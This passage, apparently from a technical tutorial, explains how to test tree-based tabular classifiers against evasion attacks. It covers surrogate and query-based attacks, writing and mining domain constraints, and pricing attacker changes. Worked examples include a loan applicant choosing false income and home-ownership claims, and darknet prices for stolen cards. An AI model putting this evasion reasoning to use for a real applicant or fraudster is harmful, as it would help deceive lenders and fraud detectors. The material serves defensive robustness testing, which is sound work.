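At levels C to E, the attacker trained a stand-in model, or surrogate, and submitted the records that evaded it. On the loan and phishing data, these attacks worked against all the normally trained models, even at level E, where the attacker had none of the target's training records and used a different architecture. On the botnet data, every model resisted the surrogate attacks, even when the attacker had the full training set.

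None of the surrogate attacks succeeded without domain knowledge. This is partly because the study counts any record that breaks a rule as a failure, and an attack that ignores the instalment formula will almost never satisfy it by chance.

The finding therefore applies mainly to attackers who construct feature vectors. An applicant who asks for a loan of 12,000 does not need to know the formula, because the lender calculates the instalment for her. It would still help her to know that the model uses the instalment and that a smaller loan lowers it.

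The need for domain knowledge should carry over to tree models, because a record is valid or invalid whatever model scores it. The success of surrogates is less certain to carry over. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a neural network to copy the probabilities that an XGBoost intrusion detector returned, attacked the copy, and submitted the altered records to XGBoost. On one dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, with an L-infinity radius of 0.5 on standardised features, 64.7% of the altered records changed XGBoost's decision, compared with 26.1% for random noise of the same size.

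So changes designed on a neural network can fool boosted trees. But this attacker could change every feature, and the only domain rule it obeyed was a range for each feature. It also saw the target's probabilities, which Simonetto and colleagues' surrogate attackers did not see. In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) describe earlier work that transferred attacks from a neural network to random forests, and note that it also did not address whether the altered features were consistent. None of these studies shows that a surrogate attack on trees works with valid records.

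### Attempts and feedback in practice

Whether an attack succeeds can depend on how many queries the attacker can make. At level B, Simonetto and colleagues varied the number of queries their search could make to the model. One botnet detector still classified 96.4% of the records correctly after a search with 2,500 queries, but only 1% after a search with 40,000. For the same type of network on the loan data, 2,500 queries reduced the share classified correctly to 1.7%. Each query returned a probability, so an attacker who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" would probably need more queries.

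Few real attackers could make thousands of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that an intrusion detector sends its alerts to security staff, not to the attacker. Every test also puts more suspicious traffic on the network, and spacing the tests out to avoid alarms can take days or weeks. If the system automatically blocks what it detects, an attacker can get feedback by checking which connections get through. An attacker could also buy the same commercial detector and experiment on it privately, but would have to find out which product the target uses and imitate the target's network. Apruzzese and colleagues consider the most realistic attacker to be one who changes real traffic, can guess some of the features, and has no feedback or training data. They base this on how organisations deploy detectors, not on records of actual attacks.

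A card thief usually finds out quickly whether a payment went through, but failed attempts use up cards. Melo and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, interviewed fraud experts and included the risk of having several cards blocked in their estimate of what it costs a thief to change the payment amount. This suggests that a threat model should state how many cards the thief has and how many attempts the thief can make with each. Their random search tried 500 sets of changes on each payment, far more than a thief could submit with one card, so its success rate is a better measure of the detector's weakness than of how often a thief would succeed.

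There is little evidence about what real attackers do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by academic and industry researchers, draws on three real-world case studies to argue that attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics. It adds that this is why security practitioners have not prioritised defences against more elaborate attacks. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a single real attacker who had used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about intrusion detection and considers blind changes, which need no queries and no knowledge of the model, the most practical attack.

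Attacks on tree models don't need gradients, so the lack of gradient attacks is little evidence that a tree model is safe. The lack of known evasions is also weak evidence, because when an evasion works, the system records the payment or connection as legitimate and nobody may ever examine it. Even if the cardholder later reports the fraud, the report won't show how the thief chose the amount.

Pierazzi and colleagues ignored these limits on knowledge and gave their attacker perfect knowledge of the model, so that no defence could appear strong merely because its details were secret. Apruzzese and colleagues (2021) warn that unrealistic attackers lead defenders to spend money on the wrong problems. A tester can address both concerns because limits on actions tend to last longer than limits on knowledge. The applicant cannot edit her bureau record however much she learns about the model, but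 she could learn every threshold from one leaked file. It therefore makes sense to run the test twice with the same allowed actions and fixed features, once with full access to the trees and once with a realistic number of attempts, and to report both results.

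## Writing the rules that a valid record must obey

The tester also has to write down the domain constraints in a form that a program can check, because a list of mutable features does not specify which combinations of values are possible. For example, the loan applicant can change both her loan amount and her term, but the instalment has to match them.

### Kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example |
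|---|---|
| Type | The length of a web address is a whole number |
| Range | A network packet holds at most 1,500 bytes |
| Category membership | The loan term is 36 or 60 months |
| One-hot validity | Exactly one of the columns "own", "mortgage" and "rent" equals 1 |
| Linear relation | A borrower's open accounts number at most their total accounts |
| Non-linear relation | The instalment matches the loan amount, interest rate and term |
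| If-then | If a web address contains "http", it contains at least one slash |

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses "structure constraints" for rules about a single field and its encoding, and "relation constraints" for rules that link several fields. A tester can usually find the structure constraints in the code that prepares the data. Relation constraints take more work because the tester has to know what the fields mean.

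Even the structure constraints make a large difference. Silva and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, a label-only attack designed for images, on a boosted-tree intrusion detector. Without constraints, the attack wrote values as high as 247,739 into the 0/1 columns that record a connection's state. Their tool treats a record as valid only if every such column holds 0 or 1 and exactly one column in each category equals 1. Requiring a 1 in each category can be wrong when the modeller has dropped some of a category's columns, because a genuine record can then have only zeros in the remaining ones.

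The instalment formula is non-linear because it contains powers of the interest rate, but it becomes linear in the loan amount once the rate and term are fixed. At 1% a month, the instalment is 0.0332143 times the loan amount over 36 months and 0.0222444 times the loan amount over 60 months.

### A grammar for the rules

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, define a small language for writing such rules. Its building blocks are numeric expressions. An expression is a constant, a feature, a feature's value in the original record, or two expressions joined by +, −, × or ÷. A rule then takes one of four forms:

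- a comparison of two expressions with <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >
- membership of a feature in a list of allowed values
- two rules joined by "and"
- two rules joined by "or"

Because expressions can refer to the original record, the tester can also write the attacker's limits as rules. "Past defaults = original past defaults" makes that feature immutable. "Connections ≥ original connections" means the botnet operator can add connections but not remove them.

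The language has no "if", but "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B". The rule about web addresses becomes "the count of 'http' is at most 0, or the count of slashes is above 0". The language also has no powers. For a lender with two terms and a single rate of 1% a month, the tester can avoid them by writing one case for each term:

(term = 36 and instalment = 0.0332143 × loan) or (term = 60 and instalment = 0.0222444 × loan).

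### Turning rules into penalties

A search program that uses a yes-or-no check can detect that a record is invalid, but not whether the last change brought it closer to being valid. Simonetto and colleagues therefore turn every rule into a penalty, a number that is zero when the rule holds and positive when it does not.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is a tiny positive number |
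| a = b | The absolute difference between a and b |
| a is in a list | The distance from a to the nearest value in the list |
| A and B | The penalty of A plus the penalty of B |
| A or B | The smaller of the two penalties |

For example, a borrower's record that lists 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total gets a penalty of max(0, 12 − 10) = 2. If it lists 8 open accounts instead, the penalty is max(0, 8 − 10) = 0. A record's total penalty is the sum of its penalties across all the rules, and the record is valid when the total is zero.

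How the tester writes a rule affects how useful its penalty is. Suppose an altered web address contains "http" once but no slash. With the rule "slashes > 0", the penalty is only τ, which barely steers a search toward fixing the problem. Because slashes come in whole numbers, the tester can write "slashes ≥ 1" instead, which raises the penalty to 1.

Adding penalties also raises the problem of units, since an error of 66 in an instalment would outweigh an error of 0.5 in a past default. Simonetto and colleagues scale all features to between 0 and 1. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) instead sums the squared violations, over six relations in its tabular test. Squaring gives large violations more weight relative to small ones, so it can change the order in which a search repairs a record, but not which records are valid.

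Equalities need a small tolerance. The formula gives an instalment of 398.5717 for a loan of 12,000 over 36 months, but the lender records 398.57. A rule requiring exact equality would reject the lender's own data, so the tester should accept differences of up to half a penny.

### The rules for the loan applicant

The lender in the running example offers terms of 36 and 60 months, both at 1% a month, so the 48-month loan considered earlier is not available. A valid altered application must satisfy these rules:

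- Past defaults are a whole number.
- Past defaults keep their original value, 1.
- The loan amount is a multiple of 500, up to 40,000.
- The term is 36 or 60 months.
- The instalment matches the loan amount, rate and term.
- Income is between 0 and 1,000,000.
- Exactly one home-ownership column equals 1.

The program that checks these rules needs the rate and the term, although none of the three trees uses them.

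The unconstrained attack found an evasion inside the norm ball that breaks three of the rules. It keeps the loan at 14,000 over 36 months but sets the instalment to 399 and past defaults to 0.49.

| Broken rule | Penalty in original units | Penalty in scaled units |
|---|---|---|
| Past defaults are a whole number | 0.49 | 0.049 |
| Past defaults stay at 1 | 0.51 | 0.051 |
| The instalment matches the loan (465.00, not 399) | 66.00 | 0.041 |

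Rounding the past defaults to 0 would fix only the first violation. Restoring them to 1 would fix the first two, but it would also raise the score to +0.5, and the lender would reject her. An instalment of 399 matches a loan of about 12,013, which is not a multiple of 500.

To bring the instalment below 400, she can realistically either borrow 12,000 over 36 months and pay 398.57 a month, or keep the full 14,000 and repay it over 60 months at 311.42. 12,000 is the most she can borrow over 36 months, because 12,500 would cost 415.18 a month. Over 60 months, she could borrow as much as 17,500 and pay 389.28.

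A lower instalment is not enough, however. Her past default always adds +0.6, which leaves six possible scores:

| | Income below 50,000 | Income of 50,000 or more, not "own" | Income of 50,000 or more, "own" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment of 400 or more | +1.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Instalment below 400 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Only one of these scores is 0 or less, so every valid evasion needs an instalment below 400, a stated income of at least 50,000 and a claim that she owns her home.

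### How many rules real datasets have

Simonetto and colleagues wrote rules for four datasets. The number of features in the phishing data comes from *TabularBench*, which uses the same data.

| Dataset | Features | Immutable features | Relations between features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (Lending Club loans) | 47 | 19 | 10 (3 linear, 7 non-linear) | The instalment formula |
| CTU-13 (botnet traffic) | 756 | 324 | 360 (326 linear, 34 non-linear) | Packets hold at most 1,500 bytes |
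| Malware (Windows programs) | 24,222 | 88 | 7 (4 linear, 3 non-linear) | The functions marked as imported cannot outnumber the program's total imports |
| URL (phishing addresses) | 63 | Not reported | 14 (7 linear, 7 if-then) | The hostname is no longer than the whole address |

The loan data also have 94 boundaries, a lower and an upper limit for each of the 47 features. Simonetto and colleagues set these limits at the lowest and highest values in the training data. This is convenient but too strict, because it rules out the unusual but possible case of a borrower who earns more than anyone in the training data.

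The number of rules is a poor measure of how tightly they restrict an attacker. In the malware data, each of the seven rules involves a large share of the 24,222 features, while a typical phishing rule links two. The count also depends on conventions. *TabularBench* lists the loan data with 28 features and 9 relations in one place and with 47 features and 10 relations in another. It describes all 360 botnet rules as linear.

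Good rules usually come from documents and code. For the malware data, Simonetto and colleagues took the immutable features from Microsoft's description of the file format. They derived the relations from real files and from files that an earlier attack had altered without disabling the malware. The altered files show what an attacker can produce, which may include files unlike any in the original data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, counted 14 studies that wrote their rules by hand from domain knowledge.

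Public data rarely come with enough documentation for writing these rules. *TabularBench* searched extensively for real datasets with a binary decision, clearly defined features, and relations between features that were either stated or could be inferred from the definitions. It found five. Four are the datasets in the table, and the fifth covers intensive-care patients.

Some datasets don't allow meaningful constraints. A widely used public card-fraud dataset has 284,807 transactions and 30 features, most of which its publishers anonymised with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original fields with weighted sums of them. Without the weights, nobody outside the bank can tell which columns would change if a thief spent less, or whether an altered row corresponds to any possible payment. Zeng and colleagues therefore define no semantic rules for this dataset and use it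 only as a control. Tests on it can compare models under a norm ball, but not show whether a card thief could carry out the evasion.

### Mining rules from data

When documentation is missing, a program can look for rules in the data. Ben-Tov and colleagues mine denial constraints, a type of rule from database research. A denial constraint describes a combination of comparisons between two records that should never all be true at once. Suppose the lender's past records include these four loans, all at 1% a month:

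| Loan | Amount | Term in months | Instalment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 36 | 332.14 |
| B | 12,000 | 36 | 398.57 |
| C | 13,000 | 36 | 431.79 |
| D | 14,000 | 60 | 311.42 |

The method then works as follows:

1. The program lists the possible comparisons. One record's amount can be larger than, smaller than or equal to another's. Categories can only be the same or different.
2. It searches for combinations that almost never occur. "Larger amount, smaller instalment" does occur, since loan D has a larger amount and a smaller instalment than loan A. "Same term, larger amount, smaller instalment" never occurs, so it becomes a denial constraint.
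3. It ranks the constraints, favouring those that are short, have more support in the data and have few exceptions. Ben-Tov and colleagues kept the best 5,000.
4. It picks past records to compare new ones with. Checking every constraint against every training record would take too long, so in most experiments each constraint had just one comparison record.
5. It checks the altered record. The norm-ball evasion has the same term as loan C, a larger amount (14,000) and a smaller instalment (399), so the program marks it as invalid.

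If the program had picked loan B in step 4, the same record would have passed, because 399 is more than 398.57. The mined rule captures the order of the instalments but not the formula behind them, so an instalment of 440 would pass against all four loans, although the correct figure is 465.00.

The mining program lets each rule fail on up to 1% of the data, so that one mistyped record does not eliminate a good rule. To keep the running time manageable, Ben-Tov and colleagues also limited the program to comparing each feature with the same feature in another record. "Open accounts ≤ total accounts" compares two different features of one record, so the program can only approximate it. For example, it could learn that nobody has both more open accounts and fewer total accounts than a customer with 10 of each.

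To test the mined rules, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,500 unseen records from a bank's marketing data and measured how many the rules accepted. They then altered accepted records so that each broke one of four hand-written rules. One of these rules is that a customer the bank has never contacted cannot have a result from an earlier campaign.

| Number of mined checks | Genuine records accepted | Deliberately broken records rejected |
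|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They used the set of 5,000 rules because it had the best balance of the two rates. It still rejects about one genuine record in nine and accepts a quarter of the broken ones. Each rule may fail on only a few genuine records, but a record has to satisfy all 5,000, so the exceptions add up.

The hand-written rules are imperfect. One requires every student to be single and no older than 35, which 0.2% of the bank's records contradict. Another requires every administrator to have a secondary education. All the records satisfy it, but an administrator could have a degree. Part of the mined rules' 75.1% therefore comes from rejecting people who could exist.

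CaFA attacks neural networks, but its mining step uses only the data, so a test of a tree model can use the same rules. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) has already reused the method for a different type of model.

In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) learn linear rules instead. They look for weights c that make the weighted sum of the features, x·c, close to zero for every normal record x. For 36-month loans at 1% a month, suitable weights would be 1 for the instalment and −0.0332143 for the loan amount, since the two terms cancel. For the norm-ball evasion, the sum is 399 − 465 = −66.

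An altered record passes if its sum is no more than the average for normal records plus one standard deviation. The rule as written has no lower limit, so a sum of −66 would pass unless the tester added one. The upper limit is also strict, since about 16% of normal records would fail it if their sums followed a bell curve.

Nishad and colleagues checked their weights by comparing normal records with anomalous ones. In data from a water distribution plant, the average sum was 0.0097 for unseen normal records and 0.2327 for records collected during attacks. In the loan data, it was 0.0033 for both approved and rejected applications. They used the learned rules alone for two water plants and hand-written rules for the loans.

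The gap in the water data shows that the rule separates normal operation from attacks. It is a good anomaly detector but a poor test of validity, because the plant's systems did record the readings that violated it during the attacks. A validity rule should hold for every record that can exist, including fraudulent and malicious ones. If a plant runs a rule like this one alongside its classifier, the tester should treat it as a second detector that the attacker has to evade.

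### Rules that are too strict and rules that are missing

A rule that held in the sample only by chance can hide a real attack. Suppose that none of the lender's past borrowers with a default owned a home. A mining program could then learn the rule "if past defaults ≥ 1, home ownership is not 'own'". The applicant's default is fixed, so this rule would exclude any record in which she claims to own her home, and no valid evasion would remain. The tester would report that the model is robust for her, even though she could still submit the false claim.

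A missing rule has the opposite effect. Without the instalment formula, an attack could keep the loan at 14,000 over 36 months and set the instalment to 399, and the tester would count an evasion that no applicant can carry out.

The choice of rules can change a test's result considerably. On the bank data, Ben-Tov and colleagues' attack produced valid evasions for about 78% of records under a small, weak set of mined rules and about 30% under one of the best-scoring sets. Some of that drop comes from removing impossible records and some from removing possible ones, but it is impossible to tell from the two figures alone how much is due to each.

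Which error matters more depends on what the tester wants to show. To prove that no evasion exists, a tester should leave out doubtful rules so that the proof covers every real record. But a tester trying to convince a lender that an attack works should include them, because an evasion that satisfies them too is harder to dismiss.

### Checking the rules

The easiest way to check the rules is to run them on genuine records that weren't used to write or mine them. These should include fraud, malware and bad loans, because attacks start from such records. If a genuine record fails, either the rule is wrong or the record contains an error. Passing is weaker evidence, because even if none of 1,500 records breaks a rule, up to about 0.2% of all genuine records could still break it (at 95% confidence).

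Genuine records cannot reveal a missing rule, because they already satisfy all the rules that matter. A tester can look for gaps by breaking known relations on purpose or by trying to turn altered records back into real objects. Ben-Tov and colleagues did both, using 11 phishing pages for the second test. The mined rules did not increase the number of altered records they could build as working pages. The rules captured simple facts, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler relations between the shares of different types of link on a page.

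Domain experts can judge whether a rule describes a law, a policy or a coincidence. A loan officer would know at once that people with past defaults can own homes. But no expert will read 5,000 mined rules, so the tester needs to find the ones that affect the result. A rule binds if removing it changes what the attack can achieve. In the loan example, removing one rule at a time has these effects:

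| Removed rule | What the attack can now do |
|---|---|
| Past defaults stay at 1 | Set them to 0 and borrow 12,000, with no false claim about income or home |
| The instalment matches the loan | Keep 14,000 over 36 months with an instalment of 399 |
| The loan is a multiple of 500 | Borrow about 12,040 over 36 months instead of 12,000 |
| One home-ownership column equals 1 | Record her as both a tenant and an owner |
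| Past defaults are a whole number | Nothing new, because the value is fixed anyway |
| Income is at most 1,000,000 | Nothing new, because 50,000 is enough |

The expert should start with the rules on past defaults and the instalment, and can ignore the upper limit on income. Mined rules often overlap, so removing one may change nothing because another blocks the same evasion, in which case the tester should remove the related rules together. If an evasion then appears, the expert needs to confirm that at least one of those rules is a real limit before the lender relies on the result.

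## Pricing the attacker's changes

The loan applicant has two realistic ways to get a valid application accepted. In both, she makes false claims about her income and home ownership, but in one she lowers the instalment by borrowing less and in the other by repaying over 60 months. The tester needs to put a price on each change to work out which way she would choose and whether either is worth the trouble.

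Researchers modelled the cost of evasion before they studied adversarial images. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which each feature the spammer changes has a cost. The spammer alters a message only if the total cost is less than the benefit of getting it through. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter and studied how many queries the attacker needs to find the lowest-cost message that passes. They called that message's cost the minimal adversarial cost. According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers largely replaced costs with norms once attacks on image classifiers became the main subject. Their own work reintroduces costs for tabular data.

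### Cost functions

A cost function c(x, x′) gives the amount an attacker spends to turn the original record x into x′. It is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise. It can depend on the direction of the change, unlike a norm. For example, a tenant who claims to own her home may need a forged document, while an owner who claims to rent probably needs nothing.

Lowd and Meek multiplied the absolute change in each feature by a weight and added the results. This allows some features to cost more than others, but raising a feature still costs as much as lowering it. Kireev and colleagues keep the sum but allow any price for each change:

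c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x₁′) + c₂(x₂, x₂′) + … + cₙ(xₙ, xₙ′)

The price of changing a feature need not be proportional to the size of the change. Kireev and colleagues give the example of credit piggybacking, in which someone with a good credit history shares an account with the attacker for a fee. They assume that each deal moves the attacker's credit score halfway to the maximum of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one deal, as does going from 0.9 to 0.95. Getting from x to x′ takes log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′)) deals, which they price at $10,000 each. Other studies treat this feature as immutable, which is equivalent to giving it an infinite price in the cost function.

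Adding up the prices assumes that the price of one change does not depend on the others. A forger might sell a payslip and a property document together for less than the two cost separately. The assumption also fails if one action changes several features. Asking for a smaller loan also lowers the instalment, so a tester who priced both changes would count the same action twice. Kireev and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out features that depend on each other.

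### Prices for the loan applicant

Suppose the applicant faces these prices, in dollars:

| Change | Price |
|---|---|
| Borrow less | 0.05 for each dollar of loan given up |
| Repay 14,000 over 60 months instead of 36 | 1,945 in extra interest |
| State an income of 50,000 instead of 48,000 | 150 |
| Claim to own her home | 500 |

The extra interest follows from the instalments. She would pay 60 × 311.42 = 18,685 in total instead of 36 × 465.00 = 16,740. The other three prices are assumptions. Her two routes then cost:

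| | 12,000 over 36 months | 14,000 over 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller loan | 100 | 0 |
| Longer term | 0 | 1,945 |
| Income | 150 | 150 |
| Home ownership | 500 | 500 |
| **Total** | **750** | **2,595** |

If she made both changes, the additive form would overstate her cost. It would add 100 for the smaller loan to 1,945 for the longer term, but the longer term adds only 1,667 in interest to a loan of 12,000.

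### Budgets, gain and utility

Kireev and colleagues define two kinds of attacker. One, the cost-bounded attacker, has a fixed budget and accepts any valid evasion within it. With a budget of 1,000, the applicant can afford to borrow 12,000 over 36 months but not to take the longer loan.

A utility-bounded attacker cares about profit. The gain g(x′) is what a successful evasion brings in, and the utility is the gain minus the cost:

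u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′).

This attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least some required profit t. If the gain is the same for every altered version of a record, the condition becomes a cost limit:

g − c(x, x′) ≥ t, which means c(x, x′) ≤ g − t.

Each record therefore has its own budget, g − t. Suppose getting the loan is worth 3,000 to the applicant, roughly the interest she would save if her only alternative were a lender charging 2% a month. Borrowing 12,000 gives her a utility of 2,250 and the longer loan gives her 405, so both are profitable. If she required a profit of 500, her budget would be 2,500, and the longer loan would cost more than that.

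The difference between the two attackers is larger in card fraud, where the amounts vary widely. In a conference talk, Kireev and colleagues priced three changes to a fraudulent payment of $267: $20 for a different type of card, $0.50 for a new email address and $14 for another billing country. Together the changes cost $34.50, which leaves the attacker a profit of $232.50. On a $28 payment, which the talk also mentions, the attacker would lose $6.50 by making the same changes. A single cost budget of $35 would allow both attacks.

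An attack can promise a high gain and still require more money than the attacker has. Kireev and colleagues also describe an attacker who seeks profit on a fixed budget, and in their preliminary experiments the results differed only marginally from those for the cost-bounded attacker. For the applicant, a cash limit of 1,000 would rule out the longer loan only if she had to pay the extra interest in advance. She would pay it over five years, so the tester has to decide whether the budget covers all her losses or only what she spends before applying.

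The tester must also avoid counting a loss twice. The 100 lost on the smaller loan can count either as a cost or as a reduction in the gain from 3,000 to 2,900. The utility is 2,250 either way, but the measured cost is 750 in the first case and 650 in the second, so a budget of 700 would exclude the change in the first case and allow it in the second. If the gain varies between altered records, the tester must calculate the utility of each one, because g − t is no longer a fixed budget.

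Dalvi and colleagues found a shortcut for identifying records that are not worth attacking. Their classifier adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so they could calculate how much each change lowers the score per dollar spent. If the highest rate is below the required reduction divided by the attacker's gain, every evasion costs more than it gains. Tree ensembles do not have such fixed rates. In Tree 3, claiming to own a home does not change the applicant's score at her true income, but lowers it by 0.4 once she states an income of 50,000.

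### Cost levels for tree models

Security teams may know which changes are hard for an attacker without knowing what they cost in dollars. The method of Chen and colleagues starts from such rough knowledge. An expert considers five factors:

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Money | Renting more servers |
| Function | A website that secretly mines cryptocurrency must keep the code that does the mining |
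| Suspicion | An account that tweets more than 99% of users attracts attention |
| Direction | Adding unneeded libraries to malware is easier than removing needed ones |
| Starting record | Altering a harmless file may cost more or less than altering a malicious one |

The expert then rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Each level has a limit on how far the feature may move, as a share of its highest value. Together, the limits form a box around the record:

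from xⱼ − lⱼ to xⱼ + hⱼ for each feature j,

where lⱼ is the limit for lowering the feature and hⱼ the limit for raising it.

Chen and colleagues rated 25 features of a Twitter spam detector in this way. They rated lowering an account's number of tweets as negligible and raising it as medium. For the number of internet addresses that host a spam page, lowering was low and raising was high, because the spammer would have to rent more servers from hosts that tolerate criminal content. One of their settings used these limits and weights:

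| Cost level | Largest change | Weight per unit of change |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0.08 | 1 |
| Low | 0.04 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 4 |
| High | 0 | Infinite |

Chen and colleagues also use the weights to measure how hard a model is to evade. They multiply each change by the weight for its feature and direction, then add the results. This is Lowd and Meek's linear cost with separate weights for increases and decreases. A change to a low-cost feature counts twice as much as the same change to a negligible-cost one, because the low-cost feature's limit is half as large.

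The limits can also depend on the record. In one example, Chen and colleagues allow no change to a feature of harmless records. The feature can only be raised in malicious records that score above 0.9, and can move by up to 10% either way in other malicious records. A lender could similarly set a tighter limit on changes to stated income for salaried applicants, whose payslips it can check, than for self-employed applicants.

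Chen and colleagues tried 19 sets of limits and recommend tuning them to balance accuracy and robustness. That makes sense for training, but a tester should not reuse the tuned limits, because they partly reflect which attacks the model can withstand without losing too much accuracy, not just which changes are within an attacker's means.

### Rewriting rules

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker with a list of rewriting rules and a total budget. Each rule specifies a feature, the values at which the rule applies, the change it permits, and how much of the budget each use takes. The attacker can apply the rules in any order and repeat them until the budget runs out.

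A small case comes from Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*. The attacker has a budget of 10 and two rules:

| Feature | Applies when the value is | Permitted change | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 10 | Lower it by up to 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 to 10 | Raise it by up to 1 | 4 |

The original record is (6, 8). The tree first checks that feature 2 is at most 10, then assigns one class if feature 1 is at most 5 and the other class otherwise. Applying the first rule once changes the record to (5, 8), which changes the decision at a cost of 5. The attacker could also apply both rules once at a total cost of 9, or the first rule twice at a total cost of 10, but applying the first rule twice and the second once would exceed the budget.

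The attacker pays a fixed price each time they use a rule, whatever the size of the change. Lowering feature 1 by 0.1 costs 5, the same as lowering it by 1, while lowering it by 1.5 takes two uses and costs 10. Fixed prices suit changes that need a document. The applicant's income price could become a rule that adds up to 2,000 for 150. Stating 49,000 or 50,000 would then cost 150, and stating 52,000 would cost 300. Her ownership price could become a rule that changes only "rent" or "mortgage" to "own", for 500.

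Precise rules can still describe an unrealistic attacker. For a dataset of credit-card customers, Calzavara and colleagues wrote three rules, each with a cost of 10 units. One improves a customer's repayment status by a month, another lowers a past bill, and the third raises the credit limit. The bank itself keeps all three records, so a customer cannot simply buy these changes. Calzavara and colleagues chose the features after examining their importance and distribution in the data, but the paper gives no source for the costs.

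### A limit for each feature or one for the total

A box limits each change separately, so an attacker can make all the permitted changes at once, whatever the total expense. If the loan test allowed any single change that cost up to 500, the applicant could borrow 12,000, state a higher income and claim to own her home, even though the three changes together cost 750.

The gap grows with the number of features. Under the Twitter limits in the table above, moving any feature to its limit costs 0.08, because 0.08 × 1, 0.04 × 2 and 0.02 × 4 all equal 0.08. All 25 features can move in at least one direction, so the box allows changes with a total cost of 25 × 0.08 = 2.00 just as it allows changes with a total cost of 0.08.

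Kireev and colleagues criticise limits on individual features for this reason, but acknowledge that such limits simplify the problem because a program can handle one feature at a time. A box can also support a guarantee about a total budget. If the total price is the sum of the prices for each feature, an attacker who spends at most 500 in total spends at most 500 on each feature. So if a box that allows up to 500 of changes to each feature contains no evasion, that attacker cannot evade the model. But an evasion inside the box may cost more than 500 in total.

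### Where prices come from

Some changes have a market price. Kireev and colleagues found that a stolen payment card cost about $20 on US darknet markets and a SIM card about $10. They estimated $0.10 for disguising the type of device and $0.20 for a new email address, which takes slightly more effort. Most of their home-loan features had no market price, so they assumed $100 for temporary changes, such as transferring a car to another person, and $1,000 for forging a document or permanently changing one's status.

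A market price also has to be converted into a price per record, because an attacker can use one purchase for many records. A thief who buys a card can use it until the bank blocks it, and $50 device-spoofing software used on 500 payments costs $0.10 per payment. A thief with only one stolen card still pays the full $50 for the software.

Other changes cost the attacker revenue. Lowd and Meek note that a card thief who gives up certain purchases is less likely to be detected but also earns less. *Adversarial classification* (2018) describes fraudsters replacing one very large transaction with several smaller ones. Total revenue may then stay the same, so the revenue a thief loses by making a payment smaller depends on how many more payments the thief can make.

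The applicant's loss from a smaller loan also depends on her alternatives. The price of 0.05 per dollar assumes that she can manage without most of the 2,000. If she had to borrow the 2,000 from another lender over 36 months at 2% a month, she would pay about 433 more in interest than the first lender would charge, or 0.22 per dollar.

Dritsoula et al. (2017) model an attacker who weighs the benefit of attacking against the cost of detection. Suppose the lender has probability q of discovering the applicant's false claims, and the only penalty is that it refuses the loan. She loses the 650 she spent on the claims whether or not the lender accepts her, but she gives up part of the loan or pays the extra interest only if it does.

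| Chance of discovery | Expected utility, 12,000 over 36 months | Expected utility, 14,000 over 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,250 | 405 |
| 20% | 1,670 | 194 |
| 40% | 1,090 | −17 |

A fine or a criminal record would lower these figures further. Interviews can help with such estimates. For example, Melo and colleagues asked fraud experts about the risk of having cards blocked.

The most direct evidence comes from how people respond to a scoring rule. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) report a field experiment in Kenya, where lenders score applicants on their phone use. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), another version of the study, describes an app that imitated those lenders. The researchers gave the app to 1,557 people, recorded their phone use, based cash payments on that use, and estimated what it cost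 people to manipulate the recorded behaviour.

Such an experiment can reveal a price because people stop changing their behaviour when the next step would cost more than it earns. Suppose making d extra calls costs someone ½kd² in effort and each call earns them r. Their profit is highest at d = r/k, so the observed d gives k = r/d. If a reward of 0.10 per call leads to five extra calls, k is 0.02 and the five calls cost 0.25 in effort.

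These methods suit behaviour that people can legitimately change. A lender can't pay people to forge payslips, but it could check whether unusually many applicants state incomes just above a threshold known to them. That would suggest that overstating income costs little, but not how much it costs in dollars.

### When a lower bound is enough

Defenders rarely know an attacker's exact costs, but Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound is enough. A system that is robust against an attacker with the estimated costs is also robust against any attacker whose costs are at least as high.

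If the estimated costs never exceed the true costs, every record within the attacker's budget at the true costs is also within it at the estimated costs. A proof that no evasion is possible within the budget at the estimated costs therefore also holds at the true costs.

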